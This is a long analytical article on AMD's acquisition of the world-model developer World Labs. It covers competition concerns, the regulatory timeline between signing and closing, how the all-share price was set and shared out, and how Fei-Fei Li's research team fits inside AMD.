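A more realistic concern is that World Labs could learn its rivals' plans through AMD. Before a developer runs a new model on Instinct, its engineers may tell AMD how much memory the model needs, how many chips they want and when. The 2023 guidelines cover this risk, which could arise even if AMD kept supplying every developer. Switching suppliers might not solve the problem, because Nvidia and Google also make world models. Before the purchase, AMD was one of the few large suppliers of AI chips that did not compete seriously with these developers.

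The usual remedy is a firewall, a set of rules that keeps customers' information away from the staff of the competing business. AMD has not announced one for World Labs. It may have confidentiality agreements with customers that serve the same purpose, but such contracts are rarely public.

### How much AMD's support for openness is worth

AMD has promoted an open AI ecosystem for years. At a June 2025 event, AMD (2025) presented server designs built on industry standards and named the model developers Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Cohere among its partners. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) again promises customers flexibility and choice and describes ROCm, the company's GPU software, as open.

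AMD's openness is some evidence against both kinds of foreclosure, mainly because being open helps a company in second place. AMD has to persuade developers to move away from Nvidia's software, which would be harder if they suspected AMD of favoring its own models. Open software also lets outsiders find and fix some problems themselves.

However, these are marketing statements, not binding commitments. Open software does not determine who gets chips first or what AMD's engineers tell World Labs. AMD could also lose interest in openness if it caught up with Nvidia. A seriously worried authority would want enforceable terms, such as a promise to supply rivals equally for several years.

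### The case that the deal helps competition

The main argument for the purchase is that it makes AMD a stronger rival to Nvidia. *AMD agrees to buy World Labs to fill out its AI stack* (Singal, 2026) quotes Shrish Pant, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, as saying that AMD "can't win just by selling cheaper chips" because Nvidia sells a whole ecosystem. Parv Sharma of Counterpoint Research thought the deal could help AMD narrow Nvidia's lead in software.

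If owning World Labs makes AMD's chips more attractive, Nvidia may lose sales, but customers gain a better alternative. Merger law protects competition, so it does not protect a market leader from losing business to a better product.

The prospect of cheaper or better AI chips is a weaker answer to the worry about other model developers. In 1963 the US Supreme Court held, in a case about two Philadelphia banks, that benefits in one market could not justify a loss of competition in another. If an authority found serious harm to competition among world-model developers, the benefits to chip buyers would not excuse it.

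The agencies also count a benefit only if the companies could not have achieved it without merging. AMD and World Labs were already tuning models together as separate companies, so AMD would have to show what ownership added. Its best evidence would probably be that it could now involve World Labs' researchers in confidential chip designs years in advance.

The size of the benefit is uncertain too. Pant said the purchase makes AMD a "full-stack player", but one team that specializes in 3D scenes does not close the gap in general AI software. The purchase could also make it harder for newer companies that make only chips to enter the market, if customers come to expect chips and models from the same supplier.

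The foreclosure theories look weak. Neither company had a product that was clearly essential to rivals, and AMD had more to lose than gain from mistreating its big customers. Access to rivals' information is the concern most likely to last, and a firewall could address much of it.

### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face resembles AMD's purchase of World Labs in that an AI chipmaker is buying an AI software company. Law360's *Nvidia Buying Open-Source AI Firm Hugging Face For $12.9B* calls Hugging Face one of the largest open-source AI platforms. Reuters reported on 28 October, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the Justice Department is asking how the deal would affect competition.

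DOJ officials want to know whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" by buying Hugging Face and whether it could use the company to hurt rivals, according to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026). EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026) notes that CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry but not the specific questions.

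The ability to foreclose rivals is much easier to see with Hugging Face than with World Labs. Developers publish models on Hugging Face because users look for them there, so a competing site would have to attract both groups at once. World Labs has no comparable hold on anyone, since a customer who dislikes Atlas can try another model without waiting for others to switch.

Nvidia could also use the platform in subtle ways, such as making models easier to launch on its own GPUs, giving those models better placement in search results, or putting less work into supporting AMD's chips in Hugging Face's widely used software. It could use download data to see early which models and chips are becoming more popular. These practices could hurt companies such as AMD, which publishes its own models on the site.

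Because Nvidia leads in chips, a part of the guidelines that hardly applies to AMD also applies to it. The agencies can challenge a merger that would entrench a dominant company or extend its dominance into another market. They can also examine whether a platform's owner would favor its own products on it. Because Nvidia has so few strong competitors, a small advantage for it could matter more than a large one for AMD.

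The Justice Department has also been investigating Nvidia's past conduct since the Biden administration. According to 鲍's *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*, officials are looking into whether Nvidia offered customers more of its scarce chips if they also bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, a chip start-up whose technology it licensed. If it did, that would be direct evidence of the kind of behavior they fear at Hugging Face. The investigation doesn't prove that it did, though, and may not lead to a lawsuit.

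Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will keep working with other chip and cloud companies. As with AMD's statements on openness, the value of that promise depends on whether anyone can enforce it.

Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face was still awaiting regulatory clearance on 4 December, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said the plan remained on track despite a brief change of leadership at Nvidia in November. The companies still expect to close in the first half of 2027, and the Justice Department has not announced a decision.

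## The 49 days between signing and closing

AMD announced the agreement on Monday 28 September 2026 and closed the purchase 46 days later, on Friday 13 November. It announced the completion on Monday 16 November, 49 days after announcing the agreement.

Evertiq put the interval at "about six weeks", which is too short. Six weeks from 28 September ended on 9 November, four days before the closing and a week before AMD's announcement. The four-day difference matters because an ordinary US waiting period takes up 30 of the 46 days, leaving only 16 for everything else.

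### What became public along the way

AMD published its third-quarter results on 3 November, day 36, while the purchase was still pending. *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026) reports a record quarter with data-center revenue of $8.5 billion, slightly more than AMD was paying for World Labs.

Evertiq and EconoTimes reported the completion without naming any authority that reviewed the deal or saying when a waiting period ended. The review timeline therefore has to be inferred from the law and the dates of signing and closing. The US waiting period is the best place to start, because the HSR Act almost certainly required a US filing.

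### Counting back from the closing

A US waiting period ends at 11:59 p.m. on its last day, so the parties can close the next day at the earliest. For a closing on Friday 13 November, the 30-day period had to end by Thursday 12 November. Unless the agencies ended it early, AMD and World Labs must both have filed by Tuesday 13 October. The same deadline applied to any World Labs shareholder who needed a separate clearance to receive AMD shares.

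Counting back from the announcement on Monday 16 November gives a filing date of 14 October, which is a day too late. A waiting period that began then would have run until the end of Friday 13 November. That would have allowed a closing on the Monday, but the deal closed before the period would have ended.

The rule on weekends and holidays changes some of the results, as these sample dates show:

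| Both filings received | 30th day | Waiting period ends | Days from then to closing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 28 September | Wednesday 28 October | Wednesday 28 October | 16 |
| Friday 2 October | Sunday 1 November | Monday 2 November | 11 |
| Friday 9 October | Sunday 8 November | Monday 9 November | 4 |
| Tuesday 13 October | Thursday 12 November | Thursday 12 November | 1 |
| Wednesday 14 October | Friday 13 November | Friday 13 November | Too late |

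A filing on 13 October would fit the usual practice, since acquisition agreements often give the parties ten business days to file. The tenth business day after 28 September was 13 October, because Monday 12 October was a federal holiday. If the companies used all of that time, the 46 days consist of 15 days of preparation, 30 days of waiting and a closing the next day.

Other filing dates fit nearly as well, because buyers commonly close within a few business days of meeting the last condition. AMD closed its purchase of the chipmaker Xilinx in February 2022, within a week of the end of the last US waiting period. By that standard, AMD and World Labs probably filed between about 6 and 13 October.

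The companies could also have filed earlier. If they had filed on the day they announced the agreement, the waiting period would have ended on 28 October, before AMD's quarterly results. The remaining 16 days could then be due to something else, such as a review in another country or the work of issuing AMD shares to World Labs' owners. The latest possible filing date is therefore much more certain than the earliest.

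### Why a second request does not fit

Complying with a second request starts another 30-day wait, so both companies would have had to comply by 13 October to close on 13 November. That was only 15 days after they announced the deal, and complying usually takes months.

The agencies also tend to use most of the first 30 days before issuing a second request. Even if AMD and World Labs had filed on 28 September, a request at the end of that period would have arrived on about 28 October. If they had then supplied all the requested material the same day, which no company could do, the second waiting period would still have lasted until 27 November.

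An agency can drop an investigation before the companies have finished complying with its request, for instance if the first documents they send answer its main questions. In this case, it would have had to issue the request and drop the investigation within a few weeks. That seems unlikely, because staff so close to an answer would have had little reason to make such a large demand when AMD could have given them another 30 days by refiling.

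### Could AMD have withdrawn and refiled?

Two full waiting periods do not fit between the announcement and the closing either. If AMD had filed on 28 September, used the full 30 days and refiled at once, the second period would have ended on 27 November, two weeks after the actual closing. To finish both periods by 12 November, AMD would have had to file in mid-September, about two weeks before the announcement. It could have filed on a letter of intent, but the companies would have had to be confident of the deal well before they agreed on the final contract.

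AMD would have had little reason to withdraw its filing after two weeks and refile by 13 October, although the dates allow it, because the staff would still have had half of the first period left.

A shorter version is more plausible. AMD could have filed on 1 October and refiled in early November because the staff had a few remaining questions. If the answers satisfied the staff, the agencies could have ended the second waiting period early, in time for a closing on 13 November. The dates allow this, but it requires a prompt filing, late questions and quick answers, so it is less likely than a single uneventful waiting period.

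### Early termination and filing before signing

If the agencies ended the waiting period early, AMD and World Labs could have filed closer to the closing. A two-week wait, for example, would have allowed them to file as late as 29 October. A published notice of early termination would replace much of this calculation with an actual date, but neither Evertiq nor EconoTimes mentions such a notice.

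Filing before signing could have allowed the deal to close sooner after signing. If the companies had filed at the beginning of September, an ordinary waiting period would have ended at about the time they announced the agreement, and US merger law would have allowed AMD to close in early October. The deal didn't close until mid-November, which makes a very early filing somewhat less likely, unless regulators had questions or the companies were waiting for something else.

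Their earlier partnership probably helped the two sides reach a deal and prepare the forms faster than strangers would have. But this does not help much in dating the filing, since it would have made it easier to file either before signing or soon after.

### What the end-of-year target allowed for

The companies gave themselves until the end of 2026, which was 94 days from the announcement. They used about half of that time.

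The target closing date left room for one setback in the US review. If AMD had filed on 13 October and still faced questions on 12 November, it could have withdrawn the notification and refiled by Monday 16 November. The new waiting period would have ended on 16 December, two weeks before the target date. A second request would almost certainly have pushed the closing into 2027.

AMD's lawyers therefore seem to have expected a short review, with perhaps one extra round. Nvidia and Hugging Face were aiming to close in the first half of 2027, which leaves time for an in-depth investigation. Public targets are only weak evidence of what lawyers expect, because companies dislike both missing them and advertising doubts. But AMD's early closing also suggests that its lawyers expected a short review.

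### Short reviews in other countries

The US calculation cannot show whether other authorities also reviewed the purchase. Initial reviews in Germany, Austria and India all take about a month. If AMD had filed in all three countries by 12 October, each review could have finished by 12 November, during the US wait, and the purchase would have closed on the same day as with the US review alone.

EU and Chinese reviews would have been harder to fit into the 49 days. The European Commission's first phase takes 25 working days, about five weeks, and companies normally discuss a draft with its staff for some weeks before they file. China's first phase takes up to 30 days, but that period starts only when the authority accepts the filing as complete, which can also take weeks. AMD would have had to start work on either filing before the announcement or get unusually quick treatment. This is consistent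 with the earlier conclusion that World Labs' sales were probably too low for a mandatory filing in the EU or China.

The closing date says even less about the United Kingdom, where AMD had no duty to file.

Germany and Austria publish the mergers that companies notify to them, so an entry on either list would be much better evidence than the dates alone. Still, any authority whose approval the law required had very probably finished by 13 November, because otherwise AMD would have closed without a required approval. Companies occasionally do that. Illumina completed its purchase of Grail in August 2021 while the European Commission was still investigating it, and the Commission later fined Illumina €432 million, then dropped the fine after Illumina won in court. AMD had little reason to take such a risk, since its own target for closing was still seven weeks away.

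### How long AMD's other purchases took

AMD has made several large acquisitions since 2020, which took from about a month to more than 15 months to complete. The table shows the number of days from each deal's announcement to its completion.

| Company | Agreement announced | Completed | Days | Announced value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xilinx | 27 October 2020 | 14 February 2022 | 475 | $35 billion in shares |
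| ZT Systems | 19 August 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 224 | $4.9 billion in cash and shares |
| Taalas | 6 August 2026 | 17 November 2026 | 103 | About $2.9 billion in cash and shares |
| World Labs | 28 September 2026 | 13 November 2026 | 46 | $8.2 billion in shares |
| Silo AI | 10 July 2024 | 12 August 2024 | 33 | $665 million in cash |

AMD completed its acquisition of World Labs faster than those of ZT Systems and Taalas, even though World Labs cost more than the other two combined. Differences in what the companies sold, and where they sold it, explain the closing times better than price does.

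Xilinx made field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips that customers can reconfigure after manufacture. It sold to customers in many countries, including China, so several authorities had the power to review the purchase. It also had about half of the world FPGA market, which gave them a reason to examine the deal.

Most of the regulatory reviews of AMD's Xilinx acquisition did not take very long. The first US waiting period ended in January 2021, less than three months after the announcement, and the British and EU authorities cleared the deal at the end of June. China's authority took until January 2022, almost seven months longer than the Europeans. It was concerned that AMD could use its processors and Xilinx's FPGAs together to squeeze out competitors, so it barred AMD from forcing Chinese customers to buy the products as a bundle and required AMD to keep the products compatible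 with other companies' chips.

China approved AMD's acquisition of Xilinx more than a year after the US waiting period ended, so the US clearance had lapsed. The companies had to file again and wait until February 2022.

AMD's purchase of Xilinx also required votes by both companies' shareholders, because Xilinx was publicly listed and AMD was issuing so many new shares. World Labs was private, and AMD issued far too few shares in that deal to need a vote by its own shareholders.

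ZT Systems was an American company that designed and built servers for large data centers. Neowin's *AMD to acquire ZT Systems* quotes its chief executive, Frank Zhang, saying it had spent almost 30 years becoming a leading supplier to the world's largest cloud companies. Its annual sales were reportedly about $10 billion, enough to reach sales thresholds that a young research company would not meet. ZT also built systems around Nvidia's chips, so authorities had reason to ask whether AMD would treat those systems fairly. Both facts help explain why AMD needed more than seven months to complete the purchase, although its own planning may also have contributed. AMD wanted ZT's designers and intended to sell the factories. When AMD completed the purchase, it said the design teams would work with its data-center and AI groups.

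AMD's purchase of **Taalas** was the closest in time to its purchase of World Labs. AMD completed it on 17 November, the day after announcing the completion of the World Labs deal, according to 박 (2026), in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*. Taalas, a Toronto start-up founded in 2023, builds a particular AI model's data directly into the circuits of a chip. This makes the model faster and saves power, but ties the chip to that model. The deal is worth about $2.9 billion, including up to $1.4 billion that AMD will pay only if certain conditions are met.

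AMD agreed to buy Taalas 53 days before it announced the World Labs deal, but completed the Taalas purchase four days after the World Labs deal closed. In August, AMD had said that the Taalas purchase was "subject to regulatory approvals", the same phrase it used for World Labs. The Taalas deal took more than twice as long to close, so the phrase did not indicate how long a review would take.

Canada's screening of foreign purchases of Canadian companies probably accounts for much of the difference. This national security review has a first stage of up to 45 days and can be extended. World Labs, with an American buyer, would not ordinarily face a similar review at home. Taalas also makes AI chips, as AMD does, so a competition authority would have had a more direct overlap to consider. These are inferences from the kind of company Taalas is, and the 103 days could also include delays unrelated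 to regulators.

Silo AI is most like World Labs in what AMD was buying, a team of AI researchers with modest sales. AMD (2024) described the Finnish company as Europe's largest private AI lab, with customers such as Allianz and Philips. That purchase took 33 days, compared with 49 for World Labs. US law exempts purchases of foreign companies that have few assets and sales in the US. Silo AI very probably qualified, so AMD could most likely skip the US filing. The exemption did not cover World Labs, an American company. Even a quick review that raised no concerns would normally have added the time needed to prepare the US forms and wait 30 days.

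## The price in AMD shares and who received it

AMD's share price fell sharply during the 46 days that World Labs' owners waited for their shares. The contract's method for setting the price determines whether the fall hurt World Labs' owners or AMD's existing shareholders, but the companies did not explain that method when they announced the deal.

### A fixed number of shares or a fixed value

A buyer that pays in shares can promise a fixed number of them. The sellers then gain if the share price rises before closing and lose if it falls. The buyer can instead promise shares worth a fixed dollar amount. If the price then falls, it has to issue more shares, and its existing shareholders own a smaller part of the company.

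AMD paid Xilinx's shareholders a fixed 1.7234 AMD shares for each Xilinx share, according to its announcement of the completed purchase. The deal was worth $35 billion in October 2020, but AMD's shares rose so much over the next 15 months that the purchase ended up costing about $50 billion, according to Deutscher.

A later AMD deal shows how companies turn a dollar amount into shares. AMD sold ZT Systems' manufacturing business to Sanmina, an American electronics manufacturer, partly for Sanmina stock. According to an AMD filing, the companies agreed to set the number of shares by dividing $150 million by Sanmina's average share price over five trading days. The average reduces the effect of one unusual day.

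The timing of the averaging period also affects who bears the risk of changes in the share price. If the period ends before signing, both sides know the number of shares from the start, and the sellers bear the risk. If it ends just before closing, the number isn't set until then, and the buyer's shareholders bear most of the risk. Some contracts split the risk with a collar, which fixes the value of the payment only while the share price stays within an agreed range.

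### AMD's share price before the closing

AMD's market value at signing was about $1 trillion, or roughly $613 per share based on the 1,630,410,843 shares outstanding on 30 January 2026.

AMD's share price was lower by the end of October and then fell steeply. It dropped 10.88 percent on Friday 30 October to close at $504.80, and another 7.52 percent on Monday 2 November to close at $466.84, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Reports Record $13.38 Billion Quarter as Options Trade Nears Expiry* (2026). The first fall implies a close of about $566 on 29 October, so the shares lost nearly 18 percent in two trading days. They rose again after AMD published its results on 3 November and forecast fourth-quarter revenue of about $17 billion.

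AMD's shares had moved by an average of 8.4 percent after its previous ten earnings reports, according to a CNBC calculation cited by EconoTimes. A move of that size would change the value of an $8.2 billion share payment by almost $700 million.

If AMD promised a fixed number of shares, this formula gives the value of the payment on the closing day:

value at closing = $8.2 billion × closing-day price ÷ reference price

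The reference price is the price per share the companies used to convert $8.2 billion into a number of shares. AMD issued just under 15 million shares. If those shares made up the whole payment, the reference price was about $547, or slightly more.

The table shows the results of both methods using AMD's prices in the two weeks before the closing. They are illustrative because none of these dates was the closing day.

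| AMD share price | Fixed number: value of 15 million shares | Fixed value: shares needed to pay $8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| About $566 (29 October) | $8.5 billion | 14.5 million |
| $504.80 (30 October) | $7.6 billion | 16.2 million |
| $466.84 (2 November) | $7.0 billion | 17.6 million |

World Labs' owners would have lost about $1.5 billion on paper between 29 October and 2 November if the deal gave them a fixed number of AMD shares. A fixed value would have protected them from that loss, but AMD would have needed about 3 million more shares to pay them.

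### Which method fits 15 million shares?

At $613 per share, $8.2 billion would equal about 13.4 million AMD shares. AMD issued roughly 12 percent more, which has several possible explanations.

The companies may have fixed the number of shares in September, using AMD's average share price over the preceding weeks or months. If so, World Labs' owners would have borne the losses of late October and early November. AMD's shares had nearly tripled during 2026, so a long average would probably have been well below the latest price.

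They may instead have fixed the value and calculated the number of shares shortly before the closing. That would require an average price of about $547, 17 percent above the close on 2 November. The rise after the results could have made up much of that difference, and an averaging period that began earlier in October would have included some higher prices.

The gap could also come from rounding. If AMD's market value in September was closer to $900 billion than to $1 trillion, its share price was about $552. At that price, $8.2 billion is 14.9 million shares, which would account for the whole gap. The number of shares therefore doesn't show which method the companies used.

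AMD's annual report for 2026, probably due in February 2027, should at least show what the payment was worth. US accounting rules require a buyer to value the shares it issues at their price on the closing date, regardless of the figure it announced at signing. If AMD promised a fixed number of shares, the reported price could be well above or below $8.2 billion.

### How much the new shares diluted AMD's owners

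Issuing new shares dilutes existing shareholders because each old share then represents a smaller part of the company. The 15 million new shares increased AMD's total by about 0.9 percent, based on the January share count. Dividing the announced price by a market value of $1 trillion gives about 0.8 percent. The first figure is better because it uses actual shares, though AMD's total had probably changed somewhat since January.

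The purchase reduced a 1 percent stake in AMD to about 0.99 percent. AMD earned $1.46 per share in the third quarter, and spreading the same profit over 15 million more shares would have lowered that by a little over one cent. This estimate excludes World Labs' own revenue and costs, which now also affect AMD's profit.

AMD has promised far more shares to its customers than it issued for World Labs. Under its chip agreement with AMD, Meta can acquire up to 160 million AMD shares for a nominal price if it buys enough GPUs and AMD's share price reaches certain targets. That is more than ten times the World Labs total.

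The rise in AMD's share price made the purchase much cheaper for AMD's existing shareholders. If the shares had still been at their price from the start of 2026, an $8.2 billion payment would have taken nearly three times as many as the 15 million AMD used. But paying in shares was a bargain only if they were not worth more than their market price. If the share price keeps rising, the payment will turn out to have been expensive.

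### World Labs' investors and their return

World Labs' announcement of its $1 billion funding round in February named six investors, as Dina (2026), in *'AI is hobbled in efficiency'*, reports:

- AMD
- Nvidia
- Autodesk, which makes design software for architects, engineers and film studios
- Emerson Collective, the investment and philanthropic organization founded by Laurene Powell Jobs
- Fidelity
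- Sea, a Singapore company with online shopping and gaming businesses

The list was incomplete, since Latham & Watkins described the investors as these companies "among others". The venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz, New Enterprise Associates and Radical Ventures had led an earlier funding of $230 million, which World Labs announced in September 2024. Press reports at the time valued the company at a little over $1 billion. The founders and employees would also have held shares.

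The February round valued World Labs at $5 billion, according to Deutscher, and seven months later AMD agreed to pay 64 percent more. If the $5 billion included the $1 billion that the February investors put in, they made 64 percent on the September price. If it did not, World Labs was worth $6 billion after the round, and they made about 37 percent.

Autodesk invested $200 million in the round. Its stake would have been worth about $270 million to $330 million at the announced price, assuming World Labs issued no more shares before the sale. Investors from 2024 would have done much better, because they paid a small fraction of the sale price.

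World Labs' investors earned a good return for seven months, but AMD's own shares rose much faster in 2026. The 64 percent increase is still large for a company whose newest model was just coming out. It could reflect progress on Atlas, the addition of SceniX's robotics team or AMD's eagerness to secure the staff. A buyer also usually pays extra for control of a company, which a February investor did not get.

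### Did Nvidia receive AMD shares?

Deutscher wrote that Nvidia was due to make a large return on its investment but did not report how it would be paid. In an all-stock purchase, every remaining shareholder usually receives the buyer's shares. Nvidia therefore probably became a shareholder in AMD, its main challenger, at least briefly, unless it sold its stake before the closing or the contract allowed some investors to take cash.

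Nvidia's stake in AMD would have been too small to give it any real influence over the company. Even if Nvidia had supplied the entire $1 billion in February, it would have received at most a fifth of World Labs from that round. A fifth of the 15 million AMD shares is 3 million, or less than 0.2 percent of AMD. Nvidia must have supplied less than the full amount, because Autodesk and others also invested, though it may also have held World Labs shares from earlier funding.

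US merger law gave Nvidia a reason to avoid taking a large block of AMD shares. As a direct competitor of AMD, Nvidia generally could not have used the exemption for passive investors, so it would have needed its own HSR clearance to receive more than $133.9 million of AMD stock. A stake of about 1.6 percent in World Labs, which cost roughly $82 million at the February valuation, would have been enough to reach that amount. Nvidia could have avoided a filing by taking cash for part of its stake, if AMD agreed, or by selling some of its World Labs shares beforehand.

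Nvidia reports its holdings in US-listed companies every quarter, and its list for 31 December, due in mid-February 2027, may show whether it received AMD shares. Any AMD shares on the list probably came from this deal, but their absence would not prove that Nvidia received none, since it may have sold them by then.

### AMD's own stake in World Labs

AMD already owned part of World Labs. Purchase agreements normally cancel the buyer's existing shares in the target without payment, so the new AMD shares would have gone only to the other owners.

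AMD's existing stake in World Labs may have reduced the cost of the deal. If the $8.2 billion was the value of the whole company and AMD already owned a hypothetical 5 percent, the other owners were due only $7.79 billion. AMD would have paid that with 15 million shares at about $519 each, so the reference price could be lower than $547. If the $8.2 billion covered only the other owners' shares, the whole company was worth more than the announced price. The companies did not say in their September announcements which case applies.

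US accounting rules require a company that buys the rest of a business it partly owns to revalue its existing stake at the closing date and record any gain or loss. AMD bought some of its World Labs shares at the February valuation or lower, so it probably recorded a gain in the fourth quarter. That gain would not have brought in any cash, because AMD kept the business.

### Employees' shares and limits on selling

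Neither company said in September how much of the payment would go to World Labs' employees or whether they would have to stay at AMD to keep it. Start-up employees usually earn their shares over about four years, a process called vesting. Most of World Labs' staff had been there for less than three years, so many probably had shares or options that had not yet vested.

A buyer commonly replaces unvested awards with awards of its own stock that vest on the same schedule. If AMD did this and counted them in the $8.2 billion, it did not have to issue all the shares at closing, and the share total could rise above 15 million as employees earn their awards. Buyers also often ask founders to put some of their vested shares back on a vesting schedule as an incentive to stay. Accounting rules generally treat a payment that depends on future work as pay, so AMD would record it as an expense over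 several years, not as part of the purchase price.

Investors' shares are not subject to vesting, but investors may have had to wait before selling them. US securities law generally requires people who receive unregistered shares in a private deal to wait six months before selling them on the open market, which in this case would be until mid-May 2027. AMD could have shortened the wait by registering the shares for resale, which a company of its size can do almost immediately. California also offers a hearing at which a state official judges whether an exchange of shares is fair, and shares issued this way can usually be traded immediately.

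Some holders may prefer to delay selling their AMD shares for tax reasons. If an acquisition paid for in shares meets certain conditions, American sellers owe no tax on their gain until they sell the new shares. Until then, their profit depends on AMD's share price, however the contract set the number of shares.

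## Fei-Fei Li and the research team inside AMD

When the purchase closed, Fei-Fei Li became an executive vice-president and the chief scientist of AMD, reporting directly to Lisa Su. World Labs' researchers are to keep developing AI models and to help AMD's engineers work out what future chips and software will need.

### Where Li and the researchers sit

Li still leads the World Labs team with two of the other founders, Justin Johnson and Ben Mildenhall. Johnson is a former doctoral student of Li's, and Mildenhall was the first author of the paper on NeRF, a method that turns ordinary photographs into a 3D scene. In September, World Labs said the three would run the team as a "frontier research organization" within AMD.

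Johnson and Mildenhall stayed on after the closing, according to 虎嗅网's *曾在餐馆打工的她，创业不到3年，把公司卖了82亿美元* (2026), an article from the magazine China Entrepreneur. The article calls the group independent, a word World Labs did not use in September. It is unclear whether the group controls its own budget, hiring and publications, as an independent group would.

World Labs lists a fourth founder, Christoph Lassner, on its website but did not mention Lassner in the September statement. The statement named only the people who would lead the team, so the omission does not show that Lassner has left.

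AMD already had an Artificial Intelligence Group under Vamsi Boppana, a senior vice-president quoted in w.media's *AMD acquires Canadian AI chip maker startup Taalas*. In November 2025, AMD added the staff of MK1, a start-up whose software speeds up inference, to that group (Chowdhry, 2025, *AMD Completes Acquisition Of MK1 To Strengthen High-Speed AI Inference Capabilities*). Li outranks Boppana and can reach Su without going through the AI Group. But that group's engineers will probably have to build much of what the researchers ask for, and AMD did not say in its announcements who decides if the two groups disagree.

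Su and Li appeared together at CoRL, a robotics research conference, in the week the deal closed. Su said there that AMD had a fairly large robotics research team of its own, although the work was still at an early stage, according to 凤凰网's *547亿元收购后首次同台！李飞飞对话苏姿丰，详解统一世界模型Atlas* (2026). AMD now has a second group of robotics specialists, who joined World Labs from SceniX in July. It has not announced whether it will combine the two groups.

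### A team of about 70

Oreskovic noted that the companies did not give a headcount when they announced the deal. The figure of about 70, including the SceniX team, comes from the Bloomberg report in The Straits Times.

SceniX's co-founder Yunzhu Li is an assistant professor at Columbia University. *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics* (Li, Li and Casado, 2026) discusses why training robots may need a fundamentally different approach from training language models. One difference is the data. A video of a moving cup does not record how hard a hand gripped it, and collecting such data with real robots is slow and expensive. SceniX puts a virtual robot, its workbench and its sensors into a simulation that engineers can reset after every failed attempt. World Labs has used this approach to pack boxes with two robot arms and to handle cables, and has tested some of the results on real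 robots, according to 虎嗅网.

The figure of about $117 million per employee is based on the price announced in September. AMD's share price had fallen somewhat by the time the deal closed, so the actual payment was slightly smaller. The shares fell 5.58 percent to $504.28 on 16 November, which implies a price of about $534 on 13 November. AMD issued 14,978,322 shares, according to 권. At the 13 November price, they were worth $8.0 billion, or $114 million per employee.

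Both figures overstate what AMD paid for the staff alone, partly because much of the money went to investors. The $1 billion that World Labs raised in February bought between a sixth and a fifth of the company. The $230 million raised in 2024 probably accounted for another 15 to 19 percent, after dilution by the February round. Outside investors therefore held at least about a third of World Labs. That leaves at most $5.5 billion for the founders and employees, or about $79 million per person, with most of it probably going to the founders.

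Along with the team, AMD got World Labs' models, the code and data behind them, SceniX's software and whatever remained of the $1 billion in February funding. If half of that money was left, it would account for about $7 million of the price per employee.

AMD paid about $2.2 million per employee for Silo AI, around a fiftieth of the World Labs figure, based on roughly 300 employees and the $665 million price reported in insideHPC's *AMD in $665M Acquisition of Silo AI*. Silo AI earned much of its money from client projects, whereas World Labs' price depended more on its newest models and on a few researchers who would be very hard to replace.

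### How new models could shape AMD's chips

A chip company usually waits until models and the demand for them have matured, then supplies more computing power. One benefit of bringing in Li, 虎嗅网 argues, is that AMD can reverse this order. AMD has described its plan only in general terms, but it would work roughly like this:

1. The researchers build a model that can do something new, such as keeping a 3D scene consistent for several minutes.
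2. They run it on AMD's hardware and measure what slows it down. The cause could be the calculations, the memory or the connections between chips.
3. AMD's engineers use those measurements to plan future chips and to improve current systems and software.
4. The researchers run the model again to see whether the change helped and what now holds it back.

Memory is a good example of what they might find. Atlas generates a scene one view at a time, and each view has to agree with the earlier ones. A model of this type usually stores numbers that describe each earlier view, so that it does not have to process the view again. Suppose each stored view takes 0.6 gigabytes (GB), and the model keeps four views for every second of video. These figures are invented, but they show how quickly the total grows:

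- After one minute, the stored views take up 0.6 × 4 × 60 = 144 GB.
- After two minutes, they take up 288 GB. That is all the memory on an AMD Instinct MI355X, a GPU launched in 2025, so there is no room left for the model itself.

More memory would allow longer scenes, but the video could still be too slow. The MI355X can read at most about 8,000 GB per second, so reading 144 GB takes 18 milliseconds. Atlas is partly a diffusion model, so it refines random noise into an image over several passes. Reading all the stored views on each of three passes would take 54 milliseconds, but video at 24 frames per second allows only 42 milliseconds per frame. According to 凤凰网, Li told the CoRL audience that changing the viewpoint or generating in real time was very demanding with some earlier methods.

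AMD's software engineers could try storing each number with half as many bits. The stored views for one minute would then take up 72 GB, and three passes would take 27 milliseconds, which is fast enough. The researchers would have to check that the lower precision did no harm, for instance by turning the camera away from a door and back to see whether the door looked the same. If it didn't, the chip designers would have a stronger reason to add faster memory or better connections for sharing a scene across GPUs.

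AMD (2026) had already called memory "a critical constraint" in June, when it bought MEXT, a company that makes memory-optimization technology. The World Labs researchers could give AMD a better idea of how much memory the next models will need and how fast it must be.

The plan has two weaknesses. A software fix can reach the researchers within weeks, but a new chip takes years, and by then they may have abandoned the method that made the chip seem necessary. World Labs' models may also be a poor guide to the needs of AMD's largest customers, who mostly run language models. AMD would take a big risk by designing a data-center chip mainly for 3D scenes. World Labs' advice is most useful where both kinds of model need the same thing, as they often do with memory.

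### Why the research might narrow

AMD said in September that the team would "continue to focus on advancing AI model research", Gibson reports. At the closing, AMD again said that foundational model work would continue, alongside the work with AMD's engineers, according to EconoTimes. Foundational model work means developing general models that can serve many purposes, not only the products AMD sells today.

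AMD has a good reason to keep this promise. If the team stopped building new models, it would also stop learning what new models need, and AMD would lose much of the benefit it paid for. Li's direct access to Su should also help protect the research. But AMD did not promise a specific number of researchers, amount of computing power or length of time.

Product deadlines are the most obvious threat. If an important customer's model runs slowly just before AMD launches a chip, World Labs' researchers may be among the best people to fix it. If 20 of them spent half their time on such problems, the team would lose the equivalent of ten full-time researchers, a seventh of its staff. Each request might be sensible, but together they could leave too few people to train a leading model.

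The team will also have to compete with AMD's customers for GPUs. Li wanted more computing power, but AMD cannot sell the GPUs it gives to World Labs, which matters more when chips are scarce.

Robotics research could be hard to protect because it may take years to pay off. A simulated room can look real and still be useless for training a robot if its friction or the way its materials bend is wrong. Fixing such errors might do less for next year's chip sales than making a popular language model run faster.

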